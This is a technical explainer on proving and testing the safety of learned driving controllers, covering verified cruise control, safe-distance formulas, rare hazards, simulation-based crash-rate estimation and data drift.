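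To verify the controller, they translated it into a model for SpaceEx, a program that computes reachable sets. SpaceEx accepts only linear conditions, but finding the nearest typical combination requires comparing squared distances. The squared measurements appear on both sides of each comparison and cancel out, so each event becomes a region with flat sides and the translation is exact. The model is about 1,500 lines long and would be tedious to write by hand.

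The learned automaton was also incomplete, because the recorded drivers had never met certain events in some states. The researchers added transitions from these events to the initial state, where the controller makes no assumptions about what came before. They did this only for events in neighbouring regions, reasoning that measurements can't skip over a region. That is reasonable while the car follows the same leader, but if another car cuts in, the measured distance can drop from 100 metres to 20 in an instant.

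The purely learned controller failed verification both on the highway and in town. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, which contained no collisions or near-collisions, so there was no emergency braking to learn. The formula for the single-mode version shows how weak the learned braking was. Its constants are C₁ = 0.0425, C₂ = 0.0051, α = 22.37 and β = 0.1. If the car is doing 33 metres per second and has just reached a stationary vehicle, the acceleration is

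0.0425 × (−33) + 0.0051 × (0 − 25.67) = −1.53 m/s²

The paper gives a braking rate of 1.68 m/s², which would fit a β of 1, but both this and 1.53 m/s² are less than half of the 4 m/s² available. At 1.53 m/s² the car would need 355 metres to stop, and the radar in the study detects vehicles only up to 150 metres away. At 150 metres, the formula gives a braking rate of just 0.77 m/s².

The researchers then added a state in which the car brakes at the full 4 m/s² whenever the time gap falls below a set value, such as two seconds on the highway. With this addition, SpaceEx proved that the controller avoids collisions in both settings.

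SpaceEx also proved this for a follower that accelerates and brakes at random, provided the same braking state could override it. The random follower can do anything that a controller with the same limits on speed and acceleration could do, so the guarantee comes entirely from the hand-written braking rule. Engineers could therefore retrain the learned part within those limits without repeating the proof. But it also means the study did not verify that the driving learned from people was safe.

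The learned part makes the car's driving resemble a human's. The researchers gave each controller the start of a recorded human drive and the movements of the car ahead, then measured how far the controller's driving departed from the human's. They also measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which was 0.0574 for the human drivers.

| Controller | Error without braking state | Error with it | Jerk without braking state | Jerk with it |
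|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, several modes | 0.1083 | 0.1037 | 0.0037 | 0.0373 |
| Learned, one mode | 0.1124 | 0.1089 | 0.0029 | 0.0323 |
| Conventional controller | 0.1387 | 0.1391 | 0.0438 | 0.0380 |
| Neural network | 0.3451 | 0.2411 | 0.0047 | 0.0359 |

The braking state made the learned controllers slightly more human-like over whole drives but slightly worse at predicting one step ahead. It also raised their jerk about tenfold, though it stayed below that of human drivers. The learned controllers had the lowest errors with or without the braking state.

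### What the proof assumes about the car ahead

Lin and colleagues describe the leader as free to follow any physically possible trajectory, but their settings allow far less. Its speed stays between 22 and 33 metres per second on the highway and between 3 and 22 in town. It brakes at no more than 4 m/s², never accelerates, and starts 150 metres ahead. They model the follower as reacting without delay because SpaceEx can't easily keep track of past measurements.

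With these limits, the follower on the highway can close on the leader at no more than 11 metres per second. Braking at 4 m/s², it matches the leader's speed after closing about 15 metres. A two-second gap at 33 metres per second is 66 metres, so the proof succeeds by a wide margin.

The proof does not cover a stopped queue, because it assumes that the leader never drops below 22 metres per second. If the car approached one at 33 metres per second and started to brake two seconds away, it would hit the queue at about 23.7 metres per second, even with the verified controller working as designed.

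The margin in town is much smaller. A car doing 22 metres per second behind a leader doing 3 needs about 45.1 metres to match the leader's speed, and a two-second gap gives it only 44. The random follower could get into this position, so by our calculation the two-second gap used on the highway would not be enough for the urban proof. The paper doesn't state which gap it used in town. A gap of 2.1 seconds would be enough in this case.

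Lin and colleagues also tried a braking rule that does cover stationary vehicles. It brakes when the distance falls below v × v_max / (2 × 4), where v is the car's speed and v_max is the highest speed in that setting. The usual braking distance formula has v² in the numerator, but SpaceEx needs a linear condition, so the rule replaces one v with v_max. This equals a time gap of 4.1 seconds on the highway and 2.75 seconds in town. The rule passed every check, but they advise against it because such long distances would lead to poor car-following and traffic jams.

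### A safe distance that depends on both cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids a fixed time gap by calculating the distance from both cars' speeds. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. Their formula assumes that the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The follower spends its reaction time accelerating as hard as it can, then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The safe distance is

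d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_own) − v_f² / (2 a_lead)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a_accel is the follower's greatest acceleration, a_own is the braking it is sure to achieve, and a_lead is the hardest braking expected of the leader.

For example, two cars might be travelling at 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1 second, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², and braking by the follower of at least 4 m/s².

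| Part of the formula | Leader brakes at up to 8 m/s² | Leader brakes at up to 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the reaction time at 30 m/s | 30.0 m | 30.0 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Follower's braking distance from 33 m/s | 136.1 m | 136.1 m |
| Leader's braking distance, subtracted | 56.2 m | 75.0 m |
| Safe distance | 111.4 m | 92.6 m |

These distances correspond to time gaps of 3.7 and 3.1 seconds. A two-second gap, which is 60 metres at this speed, would be enough only if the leader never braked harder than about 4.2 m/s².

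The table also shows what can go wrong if someone learns the leader's braking limit from data. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few emergency stops, so the hardest braking in them might be 6 m/s² even though many cars can reach 8 m/s². If a car kept a gap of 92.6 metres based on the lower figure and the leader braked at 8 m/s², the gap would be 18.75 metres too small and the car would hit the leader at about 12.2 m/s. The proof would still be correct, because it covered only leaders that brake at up to 6 m/s².

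Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this. A higher limit on the leader's braking makes the assumption hold more often, but it also makes the car drive more cautiously. With an infinite limit, the car would have to treat every leader as stationary and, in this example, stay 167.6 metres back. They argue that regulators should choose the values, because these determine what one driver may reasonably assume about another.

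Keeping this distance is enough to prevent rear-end collisions. The proof considers one dangerous episode at a time, each beginning when the distance first falls below the safe one. During the reaction time that follows, the follower may accelerate only within its limit. It must then brake until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula makes the safe distance long enough for the follower to stop in time, whatever the leader does within its own limits. The same argument then applies to the next episode.

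The result covers only collisions in which the car hits someone from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car in the middle of a busy highway cannot guarantee that its neighbours won't hit it. They aim for the car never to cause a collision.

### Checking the safe distance by machine

The original proofs were done by hand. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) wrote out the basic rules precisely enough for a theorem prover and found several inconsistencies in the original definitions. They then considered nine automatic verification tools and concluded that none could express the problem.

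*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) proves that the safe distance prevents collisions, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover in which a person guides the proof and the software checks each step. The proof shows that every permitted action preserves a condition that holds throughout the drive: if both cars began to brake now, the follower at its guaranteed rate and the leader at its hardest, the follower would stop behind the leader. The proof keeps the speeds, braking rates and reaction time as symbols, so it covers all their permitted values, whereas SpaceEx needed specific ranges of speed and braking.

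They also proved that if the cars start any closer than this distance, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. A learned rule that keeps a shorter distance must therefore rely on a stronger assumption, such as that the car in front brakes more gently, and engineers can ask what evidence supports that assumption. Strauss and Mitsch proved similar results for two cars driving towards each other, but left sideways movement for future work.

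The formula printed in their paper omits the ρ² after the acceleration. This makes no difference for a reaction time of one second, but at two seconds, with the acceleration used above, it makes the distance 4.5 metres too short. The omission is probably a printing error, since the theorem would be false for long reaction times without the ρ². For anyone programming a car, the file that the prover checked is a safer source for the formula.

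### Braking like a person

A car can keep a provably safe distance and still brake in a way that alarms its passengers and the driver behind. Jin (2025), in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, designed a rule meant to avoid this. At each moment, the car calculates the distance B it would have left for stopping if the car ahead now braked steadily to a halt. If B is comfortably long, the car drives normally. Otherwise, it brakes at v²/(2B), where v is its current speed, which is the constant rate that would stop it in exactly that distance.

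Jin proves by hand that a car that starts from a suitable distance never collides, never rolls backwards and never brakes harder than a comfortable limit. Unlike the highway proof for the learned cruise controller, this proof covers a stationary vehicle ahead, but the car has to start braking early. Using Jin's values, which include a comfortable limit of 1.67 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, we calculate that a car doing 120 km/h has to begin braking about 373 metres from the stopped vehicle. The radar in Lin's study has a range of 150 metres, so it would detect the vehicle much too late.

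The other important assumption is that the follower can brake at least as hard as it expects the leader to. With these values, the collision proof covers only leaders that brake at up to 1.67 m/s². The first part of Jin's study gives about 9 m/s² for an emergency stop on a dry road. The model has an emergency phase for such cases, but the proof doesn't cover it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety instead assumes that the leader may brake harder than the follower.

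This difference also affects which formula is valid. Comparing where two cars would stop is enough only if they are closest either at the start or once both have stopped. Jin shows that this can fail when the follower brakes harder than the leader and stops sooner. Suppose the follower is doing 30 metres per second, reacts in one second without accelerating and brakes at 8 m/s², while the leader is doing 20 and brakes at 2. The follower would stop in 86 metres and the leader in 100, so the safe-distance formula gives zero. But the follower gains 23 metres on the leader before slowing to the same speed, so if it starts less than 23 metres behind, it will hit the leader while both are still moving. The original formula excludes this case by requiring the leader to have the higher braking limit. An algorithm that learned both limits from gentle traffic could break that requirement without anyone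 noticing.

Jin designed this rule from principles instead of learning it from data. It has few constants, which Jin suggests should make it easier to fit to real drivers. The proof would cover the fitted rule only if the constants still met the proof's conditions.

### Repairing the learned controller

Lin and colleagues made their controller safe by overriding it. Another approach is to find where the learned controller goes wrong and change it there.

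Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this with decision trees. Their method, VIPER, starts with a neural network that already performs a task well. It trains a tree to copy the network, runs the tree, computes the network's action for each situation the tree reached, and adds these examples to the training data. VIPER gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would badly hurt performance, which keeps the tree small because it doesn't add branches for choices that hardly matter.

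One of their trees, with 31 nodes, played a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The network it copied had a perfect average score over 50 test games, and the tree also played perfectly. The researchers then used a solver to check whether the tree could ever lose, and found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. They added one question at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that region, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

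VIPER wasn't tested on driving, and in Pong the researchers knew exactly how the ball would move. Their proof for another task, balancing a pole on a cart, covered only the first ten steps and used a simplified model of the motion. The proofs apply only to the tree, not to the network it copied. The network didn't have this fault, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had others. If engineers extract a tree from a driving AI and verify it, the proof applies to the car only if the tree controls it.

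The method of Kresse and colleagues automates the repair and has been applied to cruise control. Their controllers divide the possible situations into cells and take one action in each. The program computes the reachable set until it finds a possible collision, then searches for a different action that would prevent it. If no action at that step would, the program goes back one step at a time until it finds one that does. It then changes only the cells concerned and resumes the analysis.

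The researchers repaired five cruise controllers and proved all of them safe for unlimited time. When the program was given only the rule that collisions were forbidden, repair and proof took 19 seconds on average and changed about 13 percent of the cells. Most of the changes were close to the boundary of the losing set, although the program was not given that boundary. The repaired controllers also scored better on their original task. The team also retrained the original controllers with a method that rewards safe behaviour, but none of the retrained controllers was collision-free even in simulation.

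In another of the researchers' tasks, steering a simulated car, the original controller was never unsafe in 1,000 test drives, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. The program changed 39 cells and completed the proof. The test drives had rarely visited some of these cells. The researchers can't tell whether those cells contain rare dangers that testing missed or the over-approximation raised a false alarm.

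The cruise controllers learned by trial and error in simulation rather than from human drivers. The proof covers unlimited time, but it assumes the car ahead keeps a constant speed, so it no longer applies once that car brakes.

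## Covering hazards that the data hardly contain

A rare hazard is a dangerous situation, such as a child running out from behind a parked bus, that appears rarely or never in the data from which an algorithm learned the driving rules. A proof of collision avoidance covers only the events in its model, which the model's builders choose from what they have recorded or can imagine.

### Coverage of inputs, data and hazards

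When engineers claim that they have "covered everything", they may be talking about inputs, data or hazards.

Solvers provide input coverage, meaning that their checks cover every combination of values the encoded inputs can take. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, by Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, uses a solver to check drone missions. It treats the positions of obstacles and no-fly zones as unknowns, so a single query covers every arrangement within stated limits. The model includes the drone's motion, battery, obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits, but not wind, so the proof gives no assurance about gusts.

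Data coverage, the set of situations that occur in the records, is usually far smaller than input coverage. Nine fields with five values each have almost two million combinations, and half a million crash records would cover only about a quarter of them even if no two were alike.

Hazard coverage means that the rules deal with the dangers a car will meet on the road. The small tree for following another car has only two inputs, the gap and the wetness of the road. On a dry, empty street with a bus parked at the kerb, it outputs "keep speed". Even if a solver checks every gap on wet and dry roads and confirms every property the engineers wrote down, the car will still hit a child who runs out from behind the bus. The solver can't find this counterexample because no input distinguishes the street from one without a bus. Before it can, the engineers have to add an input, such as the distance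 to the nearest place where something blocks the view of the kerb.

### How learning loses rare cases

A learned rule may ignore a hazard even when the data include a field for it. A decision tree limited to five questions per case has at most 2⁵ = 32 leaves, and the learning algorithm selects questions that improve the overall fit. Suppose 100,000 recorded moments include 40 in which a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a vehicle. A question that isolates all 40 corrects 40 answers, which raises accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. Another question might split 20,000 moments of ordinary driving into two equal groups, with drivers braking in 30 percent of one and 70 percent of the other. That corrects 4,000 answers, so the algorithm will select it first.

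Isolating the 40 moments may also take several questions, such as ones about a parked vehicle, a nearby school and the car's speed. Most algorithms pick one question at a time, and each of these may help little on its own. Pruning, which removes small leaves so that the tree doesn't fit chance patterns, makes the problem worse. If every leaf needs at least 50 examples, these 40 moments can't have a leaf of their own.

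Rare cases can disappear from tests in the same way. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) drew on 143 recorded crashes between passenger cars and built a test scenario from the most common value in each category: clear weather, daylight, a straight road, six lanes, a dry surface, no traffic signals and nothing blocking the view. Each choice is reasonable, but together they exclude darkness, ice and hidden road users. The combination may also be unusual. If each of the seven values applied to 70 percent of crashes, independently of the others, only 8 percent of crashes would have all seven.

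Neural networks have a related problem, which Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call the curse of rarity. A network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, how to change its parameters. If only dangerous moments carry information about avoiding danger, the ordinary ones add noise to this estimate and nothing else. Liu and Feng prove, under simplifying assumptions, that including the ordinary examples multiplies the variance of the estimate by at least 10^r, where

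r = −log₁₀(share of examples that are dangerous)

If one example in a million is dangerous, r is 6 and the variance is at least a million times as large. They call this growth exponential, which is true in terms of r, but the factor only doubles each time the share of dangerous examples halves.

In an earlier version of the article, Liu and Feng (2022) point out that a network learning to avoid danger needs training data on near-misses in which the car escaped as well as on crashes, because it has to learn from both successes and failures. Police crash records alone are therefore not enough, since they contain no near-misses.

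Rare conditions are only part of the safety problem. Liu and colleagues, in the first part of their 2026 study, cite a finding that over 90 percent of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Unusual conditions could still be more dangerous per mile, because most driving is ordinary too. If, for example, 90 percent of crashes and 99 percent of miles were ordinary, a mile in unusual conditions would be 11 times as likely to involve a crash as an ordinary mile.

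### What a clean record can show

If a failure has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 trials, this is 0.999^3,000, or about 5 percent. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

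This also applies to the leaves of a tree and to driving tests. A leaf with 30 examples, none of them dangerous, shows only that the true rate of danger is probably below 1 in 10. In the second part of their study, Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe in 50 cases where a pedestrian crossed at a crosswalk, and it never hit the pedestrian. By our calculation, this puts its failure rate in cases chosen the same way below about 6 percent. When pedestrians crossed where there was no crosswalk, the same software hit them 79 percent of the time.

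Fatal crashes are so rare that showing an automated car is as safe as human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Liu and Feng (2022) put the human rate at about one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that it does no worse, an automated car would have to drive 300 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of doing so. If one death occurs, we calculate that the requirement rises to about 474 million miles. Some commentators want automated cars to be up to 100 times as safe as human drivers, and showing a 100-fold improvement would take 30 billion miles without a death.

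Even these figures are based on the assumption that every mile is an independent trial of the same car on the same mix of roads. Three hundred million miles driven in sunshine provide little evidence about driving in snow, and a change to the software may mean starting the mileage count again.

An overall rate also hides how a car handles individual hazards. Suppose a child runs out from behind a vehicle once every 10 million miles. A car that drives 300 million miles will meet about 30 such children. Even if it avoids all of them, its failure rate for this hazard could still be as high as about 1 in 10, by the rule of three.

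### Making learned rules more cautious

One remedy is to count each dangerous example several times during training. Another is to lower the share of dangerous examples at which a leaf predicts danger. Within a leaf, the two have the same effect. Suppose a leaf holds 1,000 moments, of which 20 are dangerous, so it predicts "safe". If each dangerous example counts 50 times, the dangerous examples count as 1,000 against 980 safe ones, and the leaf predicts "danger". Lowering the threshold to 1 in 51 would also change the prediction. Either change makes the leaf raise 49 false alarms for every real danger.

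When a danger is rarer, a rule raises more false alarms for each real one. If one moment in a million is dangerous, and a rule detects 99 percent of the dangerous moments but also reacts to 0.1 percent of the ordinary ones, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. False alarms can cause crashes. Liu and colleagues note that a vehicle behind may run into a car that brakes hard.

Giving dangerous examples extra weight doesn't help a leaf that has none. It also magnifies recording errors, because a mislabelled moment can now count 50 times. According to Liu and Feng, existing rebalancing methods usually handle imbalances of up to about 1,000 to 1, but those in safety-critical perception for driving often exceed a million to 1.

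A cautious default avoids some of these problems. The engineers set a minimum number of examples, and the car slows down whenever its situation falls in a leaf with fewer. To claim that less than 1 in 1,000 such moments is dangerous, they need about 3,000 examples in the leaf, none of them dangerous. That minimum would often make the car slow down in places that are merely unusual, which would annoy passengers and hold up traffic. The default also works only if the fields can express what is unusual. The small tree puts a street with a parked bus in the same leaf as empty streets, which has thousands of examples, so the default never applies.

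### Rules that need no examples

People can write rules for hazards that the data lack. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019) combines a hand-written minimum gap with a learned module that predicts near-misses and collisions. The minimum gap applies even if the data include no short gaps, and the learned module can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down. The braking state that made the learned cruise controller verifiable was also hand-written. However, someone has to think of each hazard, and engineers have to repeat the solver checks whenever they add a rule, because it may contradict an old one.

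Physics can supply the numbers for such a rule. Suppose a child could step straight into the car's path from behind a bus d metres ahead. To be able to stop in time, the car needs a speed v that satisfies

v ρ + v² / (2b) ≤ d

where ρ is the reaction time and b is the braking rate. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the highest safe speed is 10.7 metres per second (24 mph) at a distance of 15 metres and 5.3 metres per second (12 mph) at 5 metres. It falls to zero as the car reaches the bus, so a car that followed this bound literally could never pass one. To let it pass, engineers have to assume some sideways distance between the bus and the car's path and a limit on how fast a child can run. The proof then doesn't cover a faster child.

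### Searching for failures in simulation

Engineers can also look for hazards by having a program vary the movements of simulated road users until the tested car crashes. Each crash it finds is a concrete case that may require a new rule or a new field. The search doesn't show how often the case would occur on the road, and finding no crash doesn't prove that none is possible.

*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) notes that these searches often scale poorly to traffic with many vehicles and frequently rely on a few hand-picked variables. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) warns that methods that deliberately challenge the car can make the simulated traffic less natural. If a car crashes only when three drivers swerve at it at once, changing its rules to prevent that crash may make it worse at ordinary driving.

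### Oversampling danger and correcting the weights

To estimate how often a car crashes, engineers can make dangerous events more common in simulation and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, write the estimate as

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(x) p(x) / q(x)

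where n is the number of simulated trips, I(x) is 1 if trip x ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the trip's probability in ordinary traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation.

In an invented example, the car ahead brakes hard on 1 trip in 10,000, and the tested car crashes on a tenth of those trips and on no others. The true rate is therefore 1 crash per 100,000 trips, but the engineers don't know this.

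| | Ordinary simulation | Altered simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trips simulated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of hard braking per trip | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Expected trips with hard braking | 0.1 | 500 |
| Expected crashes | 0.01 | 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Expected estimate of crashes per trip | 0.00001 | 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001 |

Both simulations estimate the crash rate correctly on average. But 99 percent of the time, the 1,000 ordinary trips would include no crash, so the engineers would estimate a rate of zero. The altered simulation has a typical error of about 14 percent, and ordinary simulation would need about 5.3 million trips to be as precise.

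Real traffic is harder because each trip involves many choices by many drivers. A trip's weight is the product of the ratios for all the altered choices. If a program altered 100 choices and each ratio were either 0.5 or 1.5, the weights could range from about 10⁻³⁰ to 10¹⁷, and a few trips would largely determine the estimate. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) solved this problem in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* by altering only the most critical vehicles at critical moments. They justify this by noting that 91.5 percent of fatal injuries in American traffic crashes in 2018 involved only one or two vehicles. The other simulated drivers chose among 33 actions each second, such as changing lanes or accelerating by a certain amount, at frequencies taken from recordings in Michigan. The method reduced the testing needed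 by several orders of magnitude compared with ordinary simulation.

The group then used dense reinforcement learning to train neural networks to control the dangerous vehicles. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the researchers removed the long stretches of data in which everyone behaves as expected and kept moments that demand action, such as a driver running a red light. Yang and colleagues, who adapted the method, write that the program deletes the harmless states from a sequence, joins the critical ones, and passes the final outcome back along the shortened sequence, so the network learns which earlier moves led to a crash. The Michigan researchers tested real cars among virtual traffic on two test tracks and report that the method cut the test miles required by 99.99 percent, so 10,000 miles could replace 100 million.

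Liu and colleagues used this approach in 2026 to estimate Autoware.Universe's crash rate. They first checked the simulated traffic without the automated car and found that drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data, with a similar mix of crash types. Testing Autoware.Universe revealed that it could not navigate certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly, a fault the researchers had not known about. They reported it to the developers, who fixed it.

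Corrected weights can still give a badly wrong estimate when engineers don't know which events to make more common. To extend the invented example, suppose a cyclist swerves in front of the car on 1 trip in 100,000, and the car always hits the cyclist. This doubles the true crash rate. But if the program makes only hard braking more common, 99 percent of simulations of 1,000 trips include no swerving cyclist, so the estimate is usually about half the true rate. Yang and colleagues describe this risk when the program uses a stand-in model of the tested car to choose which events to make more common. If the real car has weaknesses that the stand-in lacks, the estimated crash rate may be too low. They reduce the risk by combining several stand-ins and adjusting the mix as results come in.

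The simulated traffic can also be wrong. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* explains that if simulated distances at a roundabout don't match real ones, crashes could look rarer than they are. Feng and colleagues took their driving frequencies from highway recordings made in daylight on dry roads, so weighting cannot turn these frequencies into estimates for an icy night.

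### Writing dangerous scenarios in temporal logic

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a plain-language description of the danger, whereas the methods above start from traffic and look for danger. A language model turns the description into a specification in signal temporal logic. A program then changes an existing traffic scene as little as possible until the scene satisfies the specification.

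In the sudden-braking scenario, the specification requires the car ahead to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for one second, so that the tested car would hit it if it didn't react. The tested car has to keep its original movement until 0.6 seconds after the braking becomes noticeable, and must still be able to avoid the crash. If the crash didn't have to be avoidable, it might result from a situation the car couldn't have escaped rather than from a fault in the car.

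Each clause also names the one vehicle that the program may move to satisfy it. When the researchers removed this restriction, the program often met the tested car's safety requirements by moving the dangerous vehicle away, and the share of valid scenarios fell from 71 to 1 percent. The best competing method, a weighted sum of goals tuned for each type of scenario, reached 57 percent. A separate set of checks confirmed 203 of the 204 cases that the program accepted.

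The researchers had prepared the specifications used for these results. When six language models drafted the specifications instead, 152 of 698 attempts produced valid scenarios, compared with 100 of 698 when the models wrote program code. In the narrower comparison that the researchers had chosen in advance, the difference could easily have been due to chance. An automatic checker rejected 111 of the 698 first drafts and returned each to the model that wrote it, with a list of errors. One such error would be a tested car that responds to braking before the braking begins.

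NHTSA divides crashes into 37 types according to what happened just beforehand. The available data could represent 16 of these types, which account for 57.8 percent of crashes. The method produced valid scenarios for 11, which account for 46.9 percent, although only one attempt succeeded for each of four of them. Measuring coverage by share of crashes favours common hazards, because adding a hazard that causes 1 crash in 10,000 would hardly change the total.

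The researchers ran two learned planners on 100 generated scenarios from each of two data sources. The planners failed in 6 to 18 percent of them, compared with 0 to 4 percent of the original scenes. Many of the generated scenarios were fairly mild. In the valid braking scenarios from one source, the median deceleration needed by a car that reacted on time was 0.5 m/s². This rose to 2 m/s² when the specification required more dangerous scenarios. On harder braking scenarios from the other source, one planner's failure rate rose from 14 to 57 percent.

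Zeng and colleagues also retrained a planner on the scenarios. Its failure rate on dangerous test cases fell from 36.8 to 34.0 percent, whereas retraining on the unedited scenes raised it to 40.5 percent. When the example responses also kept a time gap of at least 1.5 seconds, the rate fell to 26.7 percent. But the planner drove more slowly in ordinary scenes, where its progress fell by about 4 percent of the distance the recorded driver had covered.

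The method doesn't estimate how often its scenarios occur, and each tested scenario has only one dangerous road user. Its specifications are built from gaps, positions, speeds, accelerations and distances rather than sensor readings, so they can't describe what the car can see. The method can therefore generate a pedestrian who crosses the road, but it can't be used to specify that a bus hides the pedestrian.

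### A hazard register

A hazard register is a table that links each known hazard to the field that expresses it, the rule that deals with it and the evidence that the rule works. Entries can come from crash types, human takeovers, failures found in simulation and drivers' experience. Here is an invented extract for a car that follows the rules discussed so far.

| Hazard | Field that expresses it | Rule | Proof or test | Remaining gap |
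|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary queue on a motorway | Distance and speed of the vehicle ahead | Brake before the distance falls below the stopping distance | Proof that includes a stationary vehicle ahead | A queue beyond the sensors' range or over the crest of a hill |
| Car ahead brakes harder than any in the recordings | Both cars' speeds and the distance between them | Keep the safe distance for braking at up to 8 m/s² | Proof for every braking rate up to that limit | A car that stops faster because it hits something |
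| Ice | Estimated grip | Assume weaker braking, so keep a longer distance | Proof for a stated minimum grip, and tests on an icy track | A patch of ice that the car detects too late |
| Car cuts in at a short distance | Position and speed of cars in neighbouring lanes | Brake once the other car starts to cross the line | Generated scenarios, and weighted simulation to estimate the crash rate | Cut-ins too close to avoid, and drivers unlike those in the simulation |
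| Child behind a parked bus | Distance to the nearest blocked view of the kerb | Slow down and leave more room at the side | Proof for a stated running speed, and track tests with a dummy | A faster child, or an obstruction that the car doesn't recognise |
| Police officer whose signals contradict the traffic lights | None | None | None | The entire hazard |

The last row has no field, so a solver can't help with it yet. The engineers can add a way to detect an officer's signals, or they can exclude places where officers direct traffic from the operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the system is approved. Excluding these places only works if the car can detect when it has reached one, which also requires a field.

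Each row needs an owner and a review date, because a hazard that is rare today may become common later. It also helps to record how many real examples each test is based on. A pass after 30 encounters is much weaker evidence than a pass after 3,000, and engineers can't tell the two apart if the record says only "passed".

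## Detecting data drift and renewing the verification

Data drift is a change, over time or between places, in the situations cars encounter, in what those situations lead to, or in how people record them. For example, a hazard that was rare when engineers verified a rule set may be common five years later. Drift can make a proof's assumptions false or its rules irrelevant, but it can't falsify the proof itself. The small tree for following another car never outputs "keep speed" at a gap under one second, however traffic changes.

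For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second, the safe distance of 111.4 metres calculated earlier assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If newer cars can brake at 9 m/s², the safe distance becomes 117.6 metres. If the car ahead braked that hard, a car following at 111.4 metres would hit it at about 7.1 metres per second, although the proof contained no error. Drift can also make a rule irrelevant. Once a road operator removes its toll booths, a rule about queues at toll booths keeps every property that a solver proved, but it never applies.

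### Four kinds of change

The mix of situations can change while each situation stays as dangerous as before. In the invented figures used earlier, 30 out of every million dry trips and 100 out of every million icy trips ended in a crash that caused injury. One trip in eleven was icy, so the overall rate was 36 per million. If a company moves its cars to a colder region where half of all trips are icy, the rate rises to 65 per million. A tree that stores separate rates for dry and icy trips is still right about both, but the company's forecast of its total crashes is wrong.

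The outcomes of a situation can also change. If winter tyres become compulsory, the icy rate might fall from 100 to 60 per million, which would make the tree's icy leaf wrong. Comparing old and new inputs would not reveal this change, because the cars would still meet the same roads and weather.

People also change how they record crashes. For *Evaluating Temporal Variability of Exogenous Variable Impacts over 25 Years* (2018), Marcoux, Yasmin and colleagues combined American crash files from six years between 1989 and 2014. They had to leave out variables missing in some years and match injury labels such as "incapacitating injury" and "suspected serious injury". Such changes can alter the meaning of a rule that uses numeric codes. New York's third rule applies to traffic-control codes from 2 upwards, and "none" has code 1. Suppose the state added "bicycle signal" to the list and a program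 renumbered the categories alphabetically. "None" would become code 2. Every proof about the codes would still hold, but the rule would now cover crashes without traffic control, which it used to exclude.

Other drivers may adapt as automated cars spread. If these cars always leave a two-second gap, people may learn that they can easily cut in front of them. The cars would then meet more cut-ins, at shorter distances than in the recordings. The rule itself causes this drift, so relearning it may not end the drift. A longer gap, for example, might lead to still more cut-ins. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, note that the behaviour of pedestrians and human drivers around a self-driving car can also change with traffic density, visibility and social norms.

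### How crash relations have shifted

In *Temporal instability and the analysis of highway accident data*, Mannering (2018) draws on psychology, neuroscience and economics to argue that the effects estimated in statistical analyses of road safety probably change over time, because the behaviour behind them changes. Almost all of these analyses assume that the effects stay the same.

Researchers usually check whether parameters are stable over time with a likelihood-ratio test. They fit one model with the same parameters for all years and another that lets the parameters vary, then double the difference between the two log-likelihoods. A large result is unlikely if the parameters are stable. In *A Systematic Unified Approach for Addressing Temporal Instability in Road Safety Analysis*, Shabab, Bhowmik and colleagues point out that this test doesn't identify which variable shifted. Testing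 every possible pattern for a single variable over ten years would take about 2¹⁰ models. They instead let each parameter follow a line that can bend from year to year, and test each bend.

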